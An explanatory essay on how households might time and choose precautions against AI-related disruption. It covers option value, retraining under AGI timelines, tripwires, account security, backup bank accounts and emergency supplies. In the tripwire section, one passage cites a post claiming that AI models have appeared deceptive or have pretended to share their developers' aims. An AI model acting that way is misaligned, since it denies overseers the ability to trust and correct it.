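A precaution can be worth taking but still be better postponed. The break-even probability compares taking a precaution with never taking it, but people can usually also wait. Whether they should wait depends on whether they could undo the precaution, how long it takes to put in place, and whether they will learn anything useful before it is too late to act.

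It clearly makes sense to open a second bank account now, because cyber attacks come without warning. Opening one takes between an hour and a few days, and the customer can close it again. Moving the family to the countryside is clearly better postponed. Moving back would cost thousands of pounds, the move takes only a few months, and in two years the family will probably know much more about whether it is a good idea.

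| Step | Reversible? | Lead time | Useful news in time? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy family photos to a spare drive | Yes | An hour | No | Now |
| Store drinking water | Yes | An hour, if the shops have it | Rarely | Now |
| Take a two-year evening course | No, the fee is gone | Two years | Perhaps | Needs a calculation |
| Sell the home and move away | Only at great cost | Some months | Probably | Later |

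Waiting can be irreversible too. Someone whose laptop dies before they copy the photos can't copy them afterward. It therefore helps to ask what a person could undo after acting too early and what they could undo after acting too late.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists developed the theory of option value by studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a piece of wilderness now or later, but can't restore it afterwards. If the planner will know more later about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has extra value that comparing today's best estimates leaves out. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, made that comparison.

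The extra value is

average result of choosing after the news − best average result of choosing before it

Quasi-option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more, can't be negative, because a planner can always ignore what they learn. It doesn't depend on disliking risk. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more.

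The same reasoning applies to ordinary investments. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth $386 in today's money, so the option to wait is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost sale from waiting would outweigh the risk of a low price.

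Simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) suggest that under ordinary assumptions a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. That isn't a good rule of thumb for a household's decisions about AI, because it assumes that waiting brings information. The publisher's description of the standard textbook, by Dixit and Pindyck (1994), refers to waiting for "better (but never complete) information", but for some decisions about AI that information may not come in time.

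### Retraining this year or next

Suppose, with invented figures, that a translator can take a two-year evening course in electrical work for £6,000. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI will take over most of her work in the next five years. If it does, having enrolled now will be worth £20,000 to her. If it doesn't, the course will be worth nothing. The value of enrolling now is

0.4 × £20,000 − £6,000 = £2,000

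Now suppose that if she waits a year she will know for certain which way her work is going. She will then pay for the course only if she needs it. The disadvantage is that other translators may by then be competing for the same places and first jobs, so the course will do less for her. If it is still worth £15,000, the value of waiting is

0.4 × (£15,000 − £6,000) = £3,600

and she should wait. If it is worth only £8,000, waiting is worth £800 and she should enrol now. The two choices are equally good if the delayed course is worth £11,000.

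*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a rule that leads to the same answer. Investors are advised to commit now only if delay would cost more than the chance of discovering a mistake multiplied by the size of the mistake. The translator has a 60 percent chance of wasting £6,000, an expected loss of £3,600. Delay costs her 40 percent of whatever value the course loses in the meantime. That exceeds £3,600 only if the course's value falls by more than £9,000, from £20,000 to below £11,000.

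With a £15,000 course, waiting for news is worth £3,600 to the translator and enrolling now is worth £2,000, so the option to wait is worth £1,600. On Arrow and Fisher's definition it is worth £3,600, because they compare waiting for news with waiting without any, and a year's delay without news would be worth nothing to her. Fisher treats the two measures as equivalent, but they are equal only if waiting would be at least as good as acting even when no news was coming. The £1,600 figure is more useful for someone deciding whether to enrol today.

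All of this assumes perfect news, which nobody gets. A more realistic warning sometimes fails to appear when it should and sometimes appears when it shouldn't. With a £15,000 course, waiting is worth

£3,600 × (chance of a warning if her work is going − chance of a warning if it isn't)

If those chances are 80 and 20 percent, waiting is worth £2,160, only slightly more than enrolling now. If they are 70 and 30 percent, waiting is worth £1,440, and she should enrol now. If the warning is no better than a coin toss, waiting is worth nothing.

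Bernanke notes that uncertainty unlikely to shrink soon has no effect on the decision to invest, which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to wait until the picture is clearer. The debate over when AGI will arrive may well be as unsettled next December as it is now, so it gives a translator no reason to delay. But she might learn a lot in a year about her own trade, such as whether her agency still sends her whole documents or only machine translations to correct.

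A translator can learn some things only by trying the work, such as whether she minds crawling under floors. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whatever the planner did. In another paper, Pindyck uses the example of nuclear power stations to distinguish uncertainty about the price of labour and materials from uncertainty about how much work a project will take, which builders resolve only by building. If one in four people who start the course soon give up and lose the whole fee, a £100 taster weekend that reliably identified them would save an average of £1,500 per person. She can do the weekend while she waits for news about her trade.

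### Planning from a spread of dates

The translator's 40 percent is only one point on her timeline. Suppose her other estimates are as follows.

| By the end of | Chance that AI has taken over most of her work | Latest start for the course |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | January 2027 |
| 2031 | 40% | January 2030 |
| 2034 | 50% | January 2033 |
| 2046 | 70% | January 2045 |

Her median date is 2034. If she planned from that date alone, she might enrol in January 2033 to finish by then, with an even chance that her work would already be gone. To cut that chance to 15 percent, she would have to start next month. Anyone planning a step with a long lead time can choose how large a chance of being late they can accept, find the date by which the event becomes that likely, and count back the lead time from that date.

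Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on AI governance, makes the general case for planning this way in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He thinks people should adopt broad timelines instead of asking whether short or long ones are correct. Well-informed experts disagree so much that anyone who makes a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that someone else has a better one. Individual experts' forecasts are also broad. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will have arrived by then and at least a 10 percent chance that it will come after 2050. Ord's own range, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, runs from 3 to 100 years.

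Someone who accepts a range this wide can still misuse it by choosing the most convenient date because the experts can't rule it out. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because it probably won't. Another mistake is to wait until the uncertainty has gone. Ord expects it to last until the events are already happening, when only crude responses will be left.

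Ord also thinks that people give up too easily on slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value, but it would still be worth much more than a quick project with a tenth of the benefit. On the translator's estimates, the risk of being late reduces the value of a course she starts in January by about 15 percent. That might change a close decision, but it doesn't justify giving up on education.

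Long timelines also make it risky to plan around the current state of AI. By 2035, different companies may lead the field, using different technology. A course in one company's AI product might be useful by next summer, but it is a poor choice for someone who needs it to help in nine years.

### Whether short timelines should count for more

Someone can agree that the range of possible AGI arrival dates is wide and still give extra weight to the early ones. The reasons for doing so mostly apply to people trying to reduce the danger from AI. If AGI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each person's contribution matters more. An early arrival is also easier to plan for, because the companies and politicians involved are probably the ones already in place.

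Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a practical argument for acting as if AI timelines are short. If they turn out to be long, people can do something else later, probably without having closed off too many options. He also gives the counterargument that a student who has just started college can do very little by 2029, but might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much after ten years in government. Todd's compromise is to plan for a date a little later than the earliest plausible one, and to give early dates more weight if one's career is already established.

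Whether to train first or start work now can depend on how much weight you give to work done in different years. *Timelines to what?* (2026) gives the example of someone who can start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree that would make them 40 percent more effective each year until 2036. With a deadline at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equals five years at 1.4 times the effect. The essay then replaces the deadline with a rough guess about when people will make the important decisions about AI: 15 percent before 2029, 45 percent from 2029 to 2036, and 40 percent later. On those figures the degree comes out ahead, by 103 to 100. If early work also counts three times as much and work after 2036 a third as much, the degree falls behind, by about 73 to 100.

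The essay presents these weights as crude and quite possibly wrong. But the degree would still be the worse choice even if work before 2029 counted for only slightly more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. Anyone who finds the argument for early work at all persuasive would probably give early work that much extra weight.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the general claim that work on AI risk achieves more if AGI arrives soon, because more time would allow people to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. The paper concludes, with low confidence, that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve the most if AGI is 2 to 10 years away. People who can do the work themselves should focus on the earlier part of that range, and funders on the later part.

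Most of this has no bearing on a household's private choices. The shortage of people working on AI safety, for example, doesn't make an electrical course more useful to a translator. But the point about order does apply. A step that helps only if AI moves quickly has to be taken soon to be of any use, while many steps that would help only in the 2040s can wait. That is a good reason to do quick, cheap things first.

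The possibility of fast AI progress is a poor reason to neglect preparing for slow progress. The advice to act as if time is short and adjust later works only for steps that people can reverse. Someone who empties a pension because they expect the world to change by 2029 can't easily refill it in 2030 if they were wrong. A family also can't spread its bets across as many dates as a large movement can. Ord says in the interview that individuals needn't each prepare for every date, as long as somebody is preparing for each. This works for research, where everyone benefits from whichever project succeeds. But a family that bets everything on the wrong date still bears the loss, even if other people prepared for the right one.

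*Enough about AI timelines*, a 2025 post on the EA Forum, offers a way to plan without settling much of the dispute. A plan that would change with every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. A household can test its plan by moving its median date five years in each direction. If the translator would enrol with a median of 2033 but not 2035, she should look for a cheaper or shorter course.

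### How to write a tripwire

People who have good reason to postpone a step may keep postponing it. Tripwires are meant to prevent this. They have a precedent in AI policy. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes how a company or regulator could name a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, and specify the protections it would require once a model had that ability. Developers could then avoid costly protections for models that pose no such risk.

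Without a written commitment, people tend to get used to each new development. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists what someone in 2020 might have considered grounds for pausing AI development. One item is a model that appears deceptive or only pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on the list. Because the list was written in hindsight, it can't prove what people would have agreed to in 2020, which is why it helps to write commitments down in advance.

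A household tripwire needs an observation, a source, a date for checking and a step.

| Observation | Source | When to check | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency cuts the translator's rates twice within a year | Her invoices | 1 March and 1 September | Apply for the next electrical course |
| An employer stops replacing people who leave the team | The staff list | First Monday of each quarter | Book a taster weekend and see a careers adviser |
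| A family's two banks start sharing a licence | The banks' websites | Every January | Open an account at an independent bank |

"If AI gets dangerous, we'll do something" has none of these parts, and two people in the same house could disagree for years about whether AI had become dangerous. "If the experts agree that AGI is close, I'll retrain" may never take effect, because the experts may never agree. "If Metaculus moves its median forward by two years" is precise and easy to check, but such a change is weak evidence of whether a particular translator is losing work.

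The observation must also come early enough. The warning has to arrive before the event by at least

longest gap between checks + lead time of the step

If the translator checks every six months and the course takes two years, she needs two and a half years' warning. Waiting for two rate cuts may not give her enough. Acting after one would give her more time, but agencies cut rates for many reasons, so it would also cause more false alarms. She could instead shorten the lead time by saving the fee and gathering the application papers now. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* similarly distinguishes preparing a plan from carrying it out. A tripwire can also cancel a plan. If her rates are no lower by January 2030, she might decide to spend the course money on something else.

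Some events give no usable warning because everyone sees the signs at once and wants the same thing. By the time the news shows empty shelves, other shoppers have already bought the water. A bank run is worse because the warning sign is other people withdrawing their money. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. A person who had planned to open another account once people started queuing would have had less than a day to do something that takes several days.

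The only way to prepare for such events is to act in an ordinary week, when the lead time is short and nothing seems urgent. Acting then is also fairer to other people. If a family buys two weeks' worth of water while the shop is well stocked, the shop orders more, but the same purchase during a shortage leaves less for other customers.

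## Protecting accounts, data and identity

Securing an online account takes minutes and does little good once a thief has got in, so there is almost nothing to gain by waiting. Most of the usual steps would be worth taking even if AI had never been invented. The evidence from late 2026 is too patchy to show clearly how much AI has added to the danger.

### How much of the threat comes from AI

The jump in cyber incidents at British financial firms in October 2026 is weak evidence that AI is increasing such incidents, because it only coincides with the spread of AI hacking tools. Woollacott reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates those firms, counted more incidents in only one other month of the past five years. That month came before May 2025, when attackers had much less capable AI.

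British ministers blame AI for the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions on 26 November. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools, then said later in the same answer that the government was confirming it. Downing Street's statement that day used only the weaker wording. KBY Technologies, an IT firm, compared the official statements in *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* and noted that the department's public notice did not mention AI. Canada reported a similar attack on the same day, and neither government has published technical evidence.

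Claimants suffered less harm than the headlines suggested. The department took its online services down itself, as a precaution, and kept paying pensions and benefits. It had found no evidence that anyone had taken customers' data, although it was still investigating.

At the start of November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers could now find long-neglected flaws on a huge scale. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the software involved, which security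 teams originally built to test their own defences. It lets an AI model search a network exhaustively, learn from its failures and keep going at little cost. None of the weaknesses it exploited were new, and the NCSC, which sees attacks across the whole economy, thought that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The NCSC was addressing organisations, but cheaper attacks may make families worth attacking for the first time, even though they have no forgotten servers for an AI agent to find. Suppose an attempt has a 1 percent chance of stealing £200, so it brings in £2 on average. The attempt loses money if it takes £5 of a criminal's time, but makes money if software can do it for 5p. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

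Fraud losses are large, but the main totals don't show how much of them involved AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, a third more than in 2023. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, put losses at £1.17 billion in 2024, about the same as the year before. Voice-cloning tools were spreading in both countries, so AI alone can't explain why losses rose by a third in one and barely changed in the other. More recently, India's cybercrime centre warned that criminals were using AI agents to break into financial systems, take money and erase the evidence (Ranjan, 2026, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*).

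AI's role is clearest in impersonation. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and the other colleagues were all fakes. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80 percent of the time. They recognised a voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This makes surveys of victims hard to interpret. In a 2024 survey for Starling Bank, 28 percent of British adults said that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year, but many of them could not have known whether the voice was a clone.

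### Eight steps in order of value

The table ranks steps mainly by how much else depends on them and how well researchers have measured them. This order won't suit everyone. For example, someone whose only wedding photos are on an old laptop should copy them first.

| Step | Main attack or loss it guards against | Rough time and money |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the main email account | A thief resetting the passwords of other accounts | Half an hour, free |
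| Use passkeys or an authenticator app | Phishing and stolen passwords | Five minutes an account, free |
| Use unique passwords | A leak at one site opening accounts at others | Two hours, then up to £40 a year |
| Update promptly | Attacks on known software flaws | Ten minutes, free until a device loses support |
| Agree a family phrase and call back | Fake calls from relatives or the bank | Ten minutes, free |
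| Freeze credit | Loans in the victim's name | Half an hour, free in the United States |
| Keep an offline copy of files | Ransomware and lost cloud accounts | An hour, and £50 to £100 a drive |
| Open a second bank account | Losing access to money | An hour, usually free |

Email is the first account to secure because most other services send password-reset links to it. A thief who controls it can search for the names of the owner's bank and shops, then take over those accounts too. The owner should give the email account a unique password, add a passkey and remove old phone numbers from the recovery settings. It is also worth checking for forwarding rules that an intruder may have left. Most providers issue recovery codes, which are best kept on paper at home.

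These precautions don't help if the provider closes the account. Madhavapeddy (2026) argues in *AI 'prepping' for the medium term* that a suspension can be about as bad as a break-in. Noah Dunnagan lost access to his Google account in November after his use of the company's AI coding agent set off a false fraud alert. Madhavapeddy recommends looking for a specialist email provider. People who own their domain name can keep their address when they change provider, but if they let the domain lapse, its next owner may receive their email.

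A passkey replaces the password with two mathematically linked keys. The website keeps the public key and the owner's phone keeps the private one. At each login the site sends a random number, which the phone signs with the private key after checking a fingerprint or PIN. The phone will sign only for the genuine site, so a convincing copy of a bank's website gets nothing it can use. An authenticator app calculates a six-digit code from a stored secret and the time, so a thief who has only the password can't log in. It is a little weaker than a passkey because a fake site can ask for the code and pass it on to the real one within seconds.

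These methods have the best evidence of any step. *New research: How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) found that codes sent by text message blocked 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted ones on Google accounts. Physical security keys, which use the same kind of signature as passkeys, blocked them all. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues, 2023) estimated that adding a further login check cut the risk of takeover by 99.2 percent among Microsoft's business customers. That would reduce a 1 in 100 risk to about 1 in 13,000. Neither study was a randomised trial, and AI has since made phishing messages cheaper and more persuasive. These messages may trick more people into typing a code into a fake site, but a passkey works only on the site it was created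 for.

Passkeys usually fail because the site also allows another way to sign in. If it still accepts codes sent by text, a thief may persuade the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card and then receive the codes. Texts are also unreliable without an attack. Cavaglieri's *5 reasons you need a backup bank account* reports that 5 percent of current-account holders surveyed by the consumer group Which? had had trouble receiving passcodes for online card payments in the past year. Losing a phone could lock out an owner who keeps passkeys only on that phone, so important accounts need another passkey on a different device.

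Many accounts still rely on passwords alone. Thieves who steal passwords from one site use software to try them on hundreds of others. *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (Thomas, Li et al., 2017) found that about 7 percent of passwords leaked from other sites also matched the victim's Google account. Using a unique password for each account removes that risk, but doesn't protect an account if its own site leaks the password. A password manager creates and remembers the passwords, and won't normally fill one in on a fake site. It is also a valuable target. In 2022 thieves stole encrypted password stores from the company LastPass, and customers with weak master passwords were in the most danger. A notebook in a drawer is a reasonable alternative for someone who would never use a manager, since few burglars look for one.

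AI has made prompt updating more important. Martin quotes Horne as saying that major suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Attackers can also use any published fix to learn how to break into devices that haven't installed it. The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. There is little data on how much updating protects a household, but turning on automatic updates takes so little effort that it would be worthwhile even if the benefit were modest. Updates can't fix flaws that nobody has reported, and they end once the manufacturer stops supporting an old phone or router.

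Since people can't reliably tell by ear who is calling, a family needs another way to check. In a public warning in December 2024, the FBI recommended agreeing on a secret word or phrase. If a daughter rings in tears asking for bail money, her father asks for the phrase. The phrase has to be something nobody could find on social media, and a frightened parent has to remember to ask for it. Calling back is more robust because it needs no preparation. The father hangs up and rings his daughter's usual number, or someone who is with her. Arup's employee could have exposed the fraud by ringing the finance chief on a known number. If a caller claims to be from a bank, most British customers can hang up and dial 159, which connects them to their bank. Neither the secret phrase nor calling back has a measured success rate.

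Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most people tricked into making a bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000. The refund rule does not cover scams that ask for cash or a payment abroad.

A credit freeze stops a credit reference agency from showing someone's file to new lenders, most of whom will then refuse to lend. American agencies have had to offer freezes for free since 2018, but people must ask Equifax, Experian and TransUnion separately and lift the freeze before they apply for a loan themselves. People in Britain have no equivalent legal right. Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, charges about £30 for a two-year warning marker that prompts its member firms to make extra checks. A freeze doesn't protect existing accounts or stop a lender that never looks at the file. It is most useful to people who rarely borrow and know that a thief has their personal details.

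*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a post on LessWrong, recommends keeping irreplaceable files on storage drives that are not connected to the internet, in case a sudden cyber attack destroys data both in the cloud and on people's computers. The drive should stay unplugged except during copying, because ransomware encrypts any drive it can reach. Drives also wear out. About 1.6 percent of the hard drives at Backblaze, a storage company, failed in 2024. If two drives failed independently at that rate, the chance of losing both in the same year would be about 1 in 4,000. That estimate doesn't hold if one fire could destroy both, so one should be kept at a relative's house. Opening a few files after each copy helps confirm that it worked.

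### The case for a second bank account

In November, before Narayan suggested a second bank account, Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA, had asked people to consider whether they had more than one. *Uk Second Bank Account Cyber Security* (Reed, 2026) quotes him asking whether customers had their "own ability to substitute" if their only provider went down. Narayan also told listeners to update their software promptly and turn on two-factor authentication. Both do more good for the effort than opening a second account, the suggestion that made the headlines.

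A backup account should be at a different banking group, according to The News International's *UK banking warning* (2026), which also warns about charges for going overdrawn at two banks. A separate licence is not enough, since NatWest and Royal Bank of Scotland have had separate licences within one group. Slashdot's *Britons Should Open Two Bank Accounts In Case of AI Cyberattacks* (2026) relays advice that LHV, a bank with its own interest in the matter, gave the Guardian. LHV said customers should choose cards from different networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, use the backup account occasionally and keep some money in it.

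Bank outages are common but usually short. Cavaglieri notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee demanded explanations from nine large banks and building societies in 2025. They reported 158 failures between January 2023 and February 2025, lasting at least 803 hours in all, or about five hours each. An outage of that length rarely costs anyone £300, the loss in the earlier example. Some failures last much longer. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, it locked out as many as 1.9 million of them and took until December to return to normal service.

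Fraud is another reason to have the account. A bank that suspects a scam may cancel a customer's card or freeze the account, and Cavaglieri suggests keeping enough money elsewhere to cover groceries, housing and utility bills in the meantime. Published outage figures don't include these cases because the bank's systems are still working. For someone who has no other way to pay, these ordinary benefits may be enough to make opening the account a no-regret action.

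The main objection is that two unrelated banks can still fail together. A Google Cloud outage in October 2026 disrupted several British banks at once, along with other businesses and the courts. Banks also share payment systems, and AI could help attackers hit many of them in the same week. If r is the share of failures at the main bank that would also disable the second account, the break-even probability in the earlier example becomes

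15 / [300 × (1 − r)]

It is 5 percent a year if no failures are shared, 7.5 percent if a third are shared, and 50 percent if nine in ten are, as might be the case at a sister brand.

The objection weakens the case for a backup account but doesn't defeat it unless nearly all failures are shared. It does make the way the account is set up more important. If an attack stops transfers between banks but leaves card payments working, people can buy food with the backup account only if it already has money in it, say £200. If Visa's network fails, a Mastercard may work. If every electronic payment fails, neither account helps, which is why the government's Be Ready campaign also recommends keeping notes and coins at home.

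### What the encryption warnings ask of individuals

Encryption hides a bank login from anyone watching the network and helps a phone confirm that an update came from its manufacturer. In late November 2026, two separate developments raised doubts about encryption.

On 30 November the AI company Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers. One of its AI models had found the results. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack that would need a quantum computer. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the main American standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations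 to keep moving to the new systems.

The other development is mostly secret. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) describes unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use. American officials responded to the discoveries by urging a faster switch to newer methods, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can't judge how serious the discoveries are.

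Both warnings concern encryption that software companies, rather than individuals, have to change, and some companies have started. Google's Chrome browser began combining one of the new lattice standards with an older method in 2024, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both. Users only need to install the updates and replace any device that no longer receives them. Changing every password would not help, because the new ones would travel over the same connections as the old. Moving money to another bank would not help either, because banks use much the same encryption.

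Information that must stay private for decades needs more care, because someone can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. A medical history will still be sensitive long after a stolen card number has expired. People can keep such files offline, on the same unplugged drives as their photographs. Scams that exploit news about quantum computing are a more immediate danger. Anyone who gets a call asking them to move their savings to a "quantum-safe" account should hang up and ring the bank.

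## Preparing a home for outages and epidemics

Many governments also ask people to keep supplies at home, since a second bank card doesn't help when shops have no power. On 22 October 2026 the British government launched Be Ready, a three-year campaign that asks households to prepare for three days without services such as power, water and phones. If most people can manage for that long, emergency workers can go first to those who can't. According to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), France, Ireland and the Netherlands use the same three-day standard. Sweden and Norway advise a week's supplies, and Germany suggests gradually building up a ten-day supply.

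The announcement gives last winter's storms and the summer's wildfires as examples. It doesn't mention AI, and much of the advice hasn't changed since the government first published it in May 2024. Ministers are also worried about cyber attacks. The campaign's home page, *Are you emergency ready?*, lists them alongside severe weather. Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026) quotes the defence minister, Wes Streeting, asking how people would cope if the payment systems at their local supermarket went down. Earlier that month, hackers had made refrigerators overheat in hundreds of French supermarkets, which had to throw the food away.

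The risk of storms makes the case for buying a torch much stronger for someone worried about AI. A torch works equally well whether a storm or a cyber attack cut the power. The more of its value comes from storms, the less a buyer loses by being wrong about cyber attacks, so two people who disagree completely about AI can sensibly buy the same kit. Past storms are a poorer guide to how long an outage caused by a cyber attack might last, because storm damage is usually local and engineers can come from elsewhere to repair it, while an attack could hit many regions at once.

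### What people lacked in the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, attributes this to several technical faults that together raised the voltage, causing generators to disconnect one after another. The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Power returned after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

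After the blackout of 28 April 2025, Spain's state polling institute, CIS, telephoned 1,752 adults for its *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (2025) and asked what had affected them most and second most.

| Problem | Share naming it first or second |
|---|---|
| No electricity at home, for example for cooking or the fridge | 62.1% |
| Phones not working | 55.5% |
| No internet | 26.3% |
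| Unable to pay by card | 9.8% |
| Unable to buy fuel | 7.4% |
| No trains, trams or metro | 6.7% |

CIS also found that 41.6 percent of people had lacked something at home. Of these, 34.9 percent had wanted a way to cook without electricity (about 15 percent of everyone surveyed), 15.5 percent a battery radio (about 6 percent), and 10 percent torches or candles (about 4 percent). Most households therefore got through the day with what they had, and the things others lacked cost little.

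The survey is a better guide to a short blackout in mild weather than to a long one in winter. Heating and drinking water hardly mattered during a 16-hour blackout in Spain in spring. Card payments ranked low partly because people could put off shopping until the next day. If hackers disabled card payments for a week but the power stayed on, cash would be much more useful than a camping stove.

Phones and the internet depend on electricity in more places than people may realise. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how grid failures spread to the internet, reports that data centres in both countries kept running on backup power. Traffic at four major internet exchanges still fell by 33 to 70 percent, presumably because home routers and many phone masts had no backup. The industry standard for data centres requires only 12 hours of stored fuel. A Spanish data centre with just that much and no delivery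 would have shut down four hours before the grid returned.

Winter outages can be far worse. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) describes the February 2021 storms in Texas, which left about 4.5 million households without power, some for as long as two weeks. Most outages were shorter, and a University of Houston survey found that Texans who lost power went without it for 42 hours on average. The survey also found that about half of all Texans lost running water. State officials counted 246 deaths and attributed about two thirds of them to the cold.

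### Three days' supplies

The campaign's checklist, *Be ready for emergencies*, lists what to keep but gives no prices. The prices in the table are rough estimates for basic goods in British shops.

| What fails | Cheapest adequate measure | Amount | Upkeep | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | LED torch and spare batteries | One for every two people | Test twice a year | £6 |
| Heat | Blankets, warm clothes, one shared room | Two blankets or a sleeping bag each | None | Free if already owned |
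| Water | Bottled water | 9 litres each, for drinking | Replace about every two years | £3 each |
| Cooking and the fridge | Tins and other food that people can eat cold | Three days' meals each | Eat and replace | £10 each |
| Phones | Power bank and a paper list of numbers | One per household | Recharge twice a year | £20 |
| News | Battery or wind-up radio | One per household | Test twice a year | £20 |
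| Card payments | Notes and coins | Three days' essentials, perhaps £35 to £40 each | Put back what anyone borrows | Only the lost interest |
| Medicines | An early repeat prescription | About a week's spare | Use the oldest first | Free, or the usual charge |

Some of these cost even less in practice. Tap water stored in clean bottles works as well as bought water if someone replaces it every six months. A car has a radio and can charge a phone, but it is dangerous to run the engine in a closed garage. In Britain, corded telephones that work through a power cut are disappearing because phone companies are due to finish moving landlines onto the internet by January 2027.

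Official advice differs on how much water people need. The British figure is 3 litres per person per day for drinking alone, with more for cooking and washing. *¿Qué debe incluir un kit de emergencia?*, from the Spanish research council CSIC, lists at least 5 litres per person for the European Union's three-day kit, which is little more than half the British amount per day. The difference costs about £1 per person, so storing the larger amount is easier than working out which figure is right.

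The lists also disagree about stoves. The EU kit includes a portable one with bottled gas, the item Spaniards most often said they lacked. The British checklist recommends food that needs no cooking, which is cheaper and much safer. Burning fuel indoors can fill a room with carbon monoxide, which killed 19 people in the Texas storms. A family that wants hot meals should use the stove outdoors and own a carbon monoxide alarm, which is worth having anyway in a house with a gas boiler.

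Medicines deserve more thought than most lists give them. The checklist advises people to request prescriptions up to five working days before they need them, so someone who reorders on the last day has no reserve. A closed fridge stays cold for about four hours without power. Most insulin keeps for around four weeks at room temperature, but other medicines may not, and a pharmacist can say which ones do. Anyone who relies on an electric medical device can join the free Priority Services Register, which power and water companies use to identify people who need extra help. Families with children under five also qualify.

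For a family of four, two torches, a radio, a power bank and a £10 first-aid kit cost £62. Water adds about £11 and food about £40, for a total of £113. If the equipment lasts five years, the water is replaced every two years and the family eats the food, the supplies cost about £18 a year. Keeping £150 in cash instead of a savings account at 4 percent loses another £6 a year in interest. The total of £24 a year is slightly less than the £30 assumed for the emergency kit in the earlier break-even example. Including two half-hour checks a year, valued at £15 together, raises it to £39.

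With the £15 of ordinary benefit and £500 of avoided loss from that example, the break-even probability is 4.8 percent a year. A loss of £500 is plausible if the family would otherwise spend several nights in a hotel, but much too high for a blackout like Spain's. If the supplies prevented only £50 of loss, the break-even probability would be 48 percent, and most families should buy only the torch, the power bank and whatever else they would use anyway. For someone whose oxygen machine runs on mains electricity, the possible loss is so large that this calculation is unnecessary.

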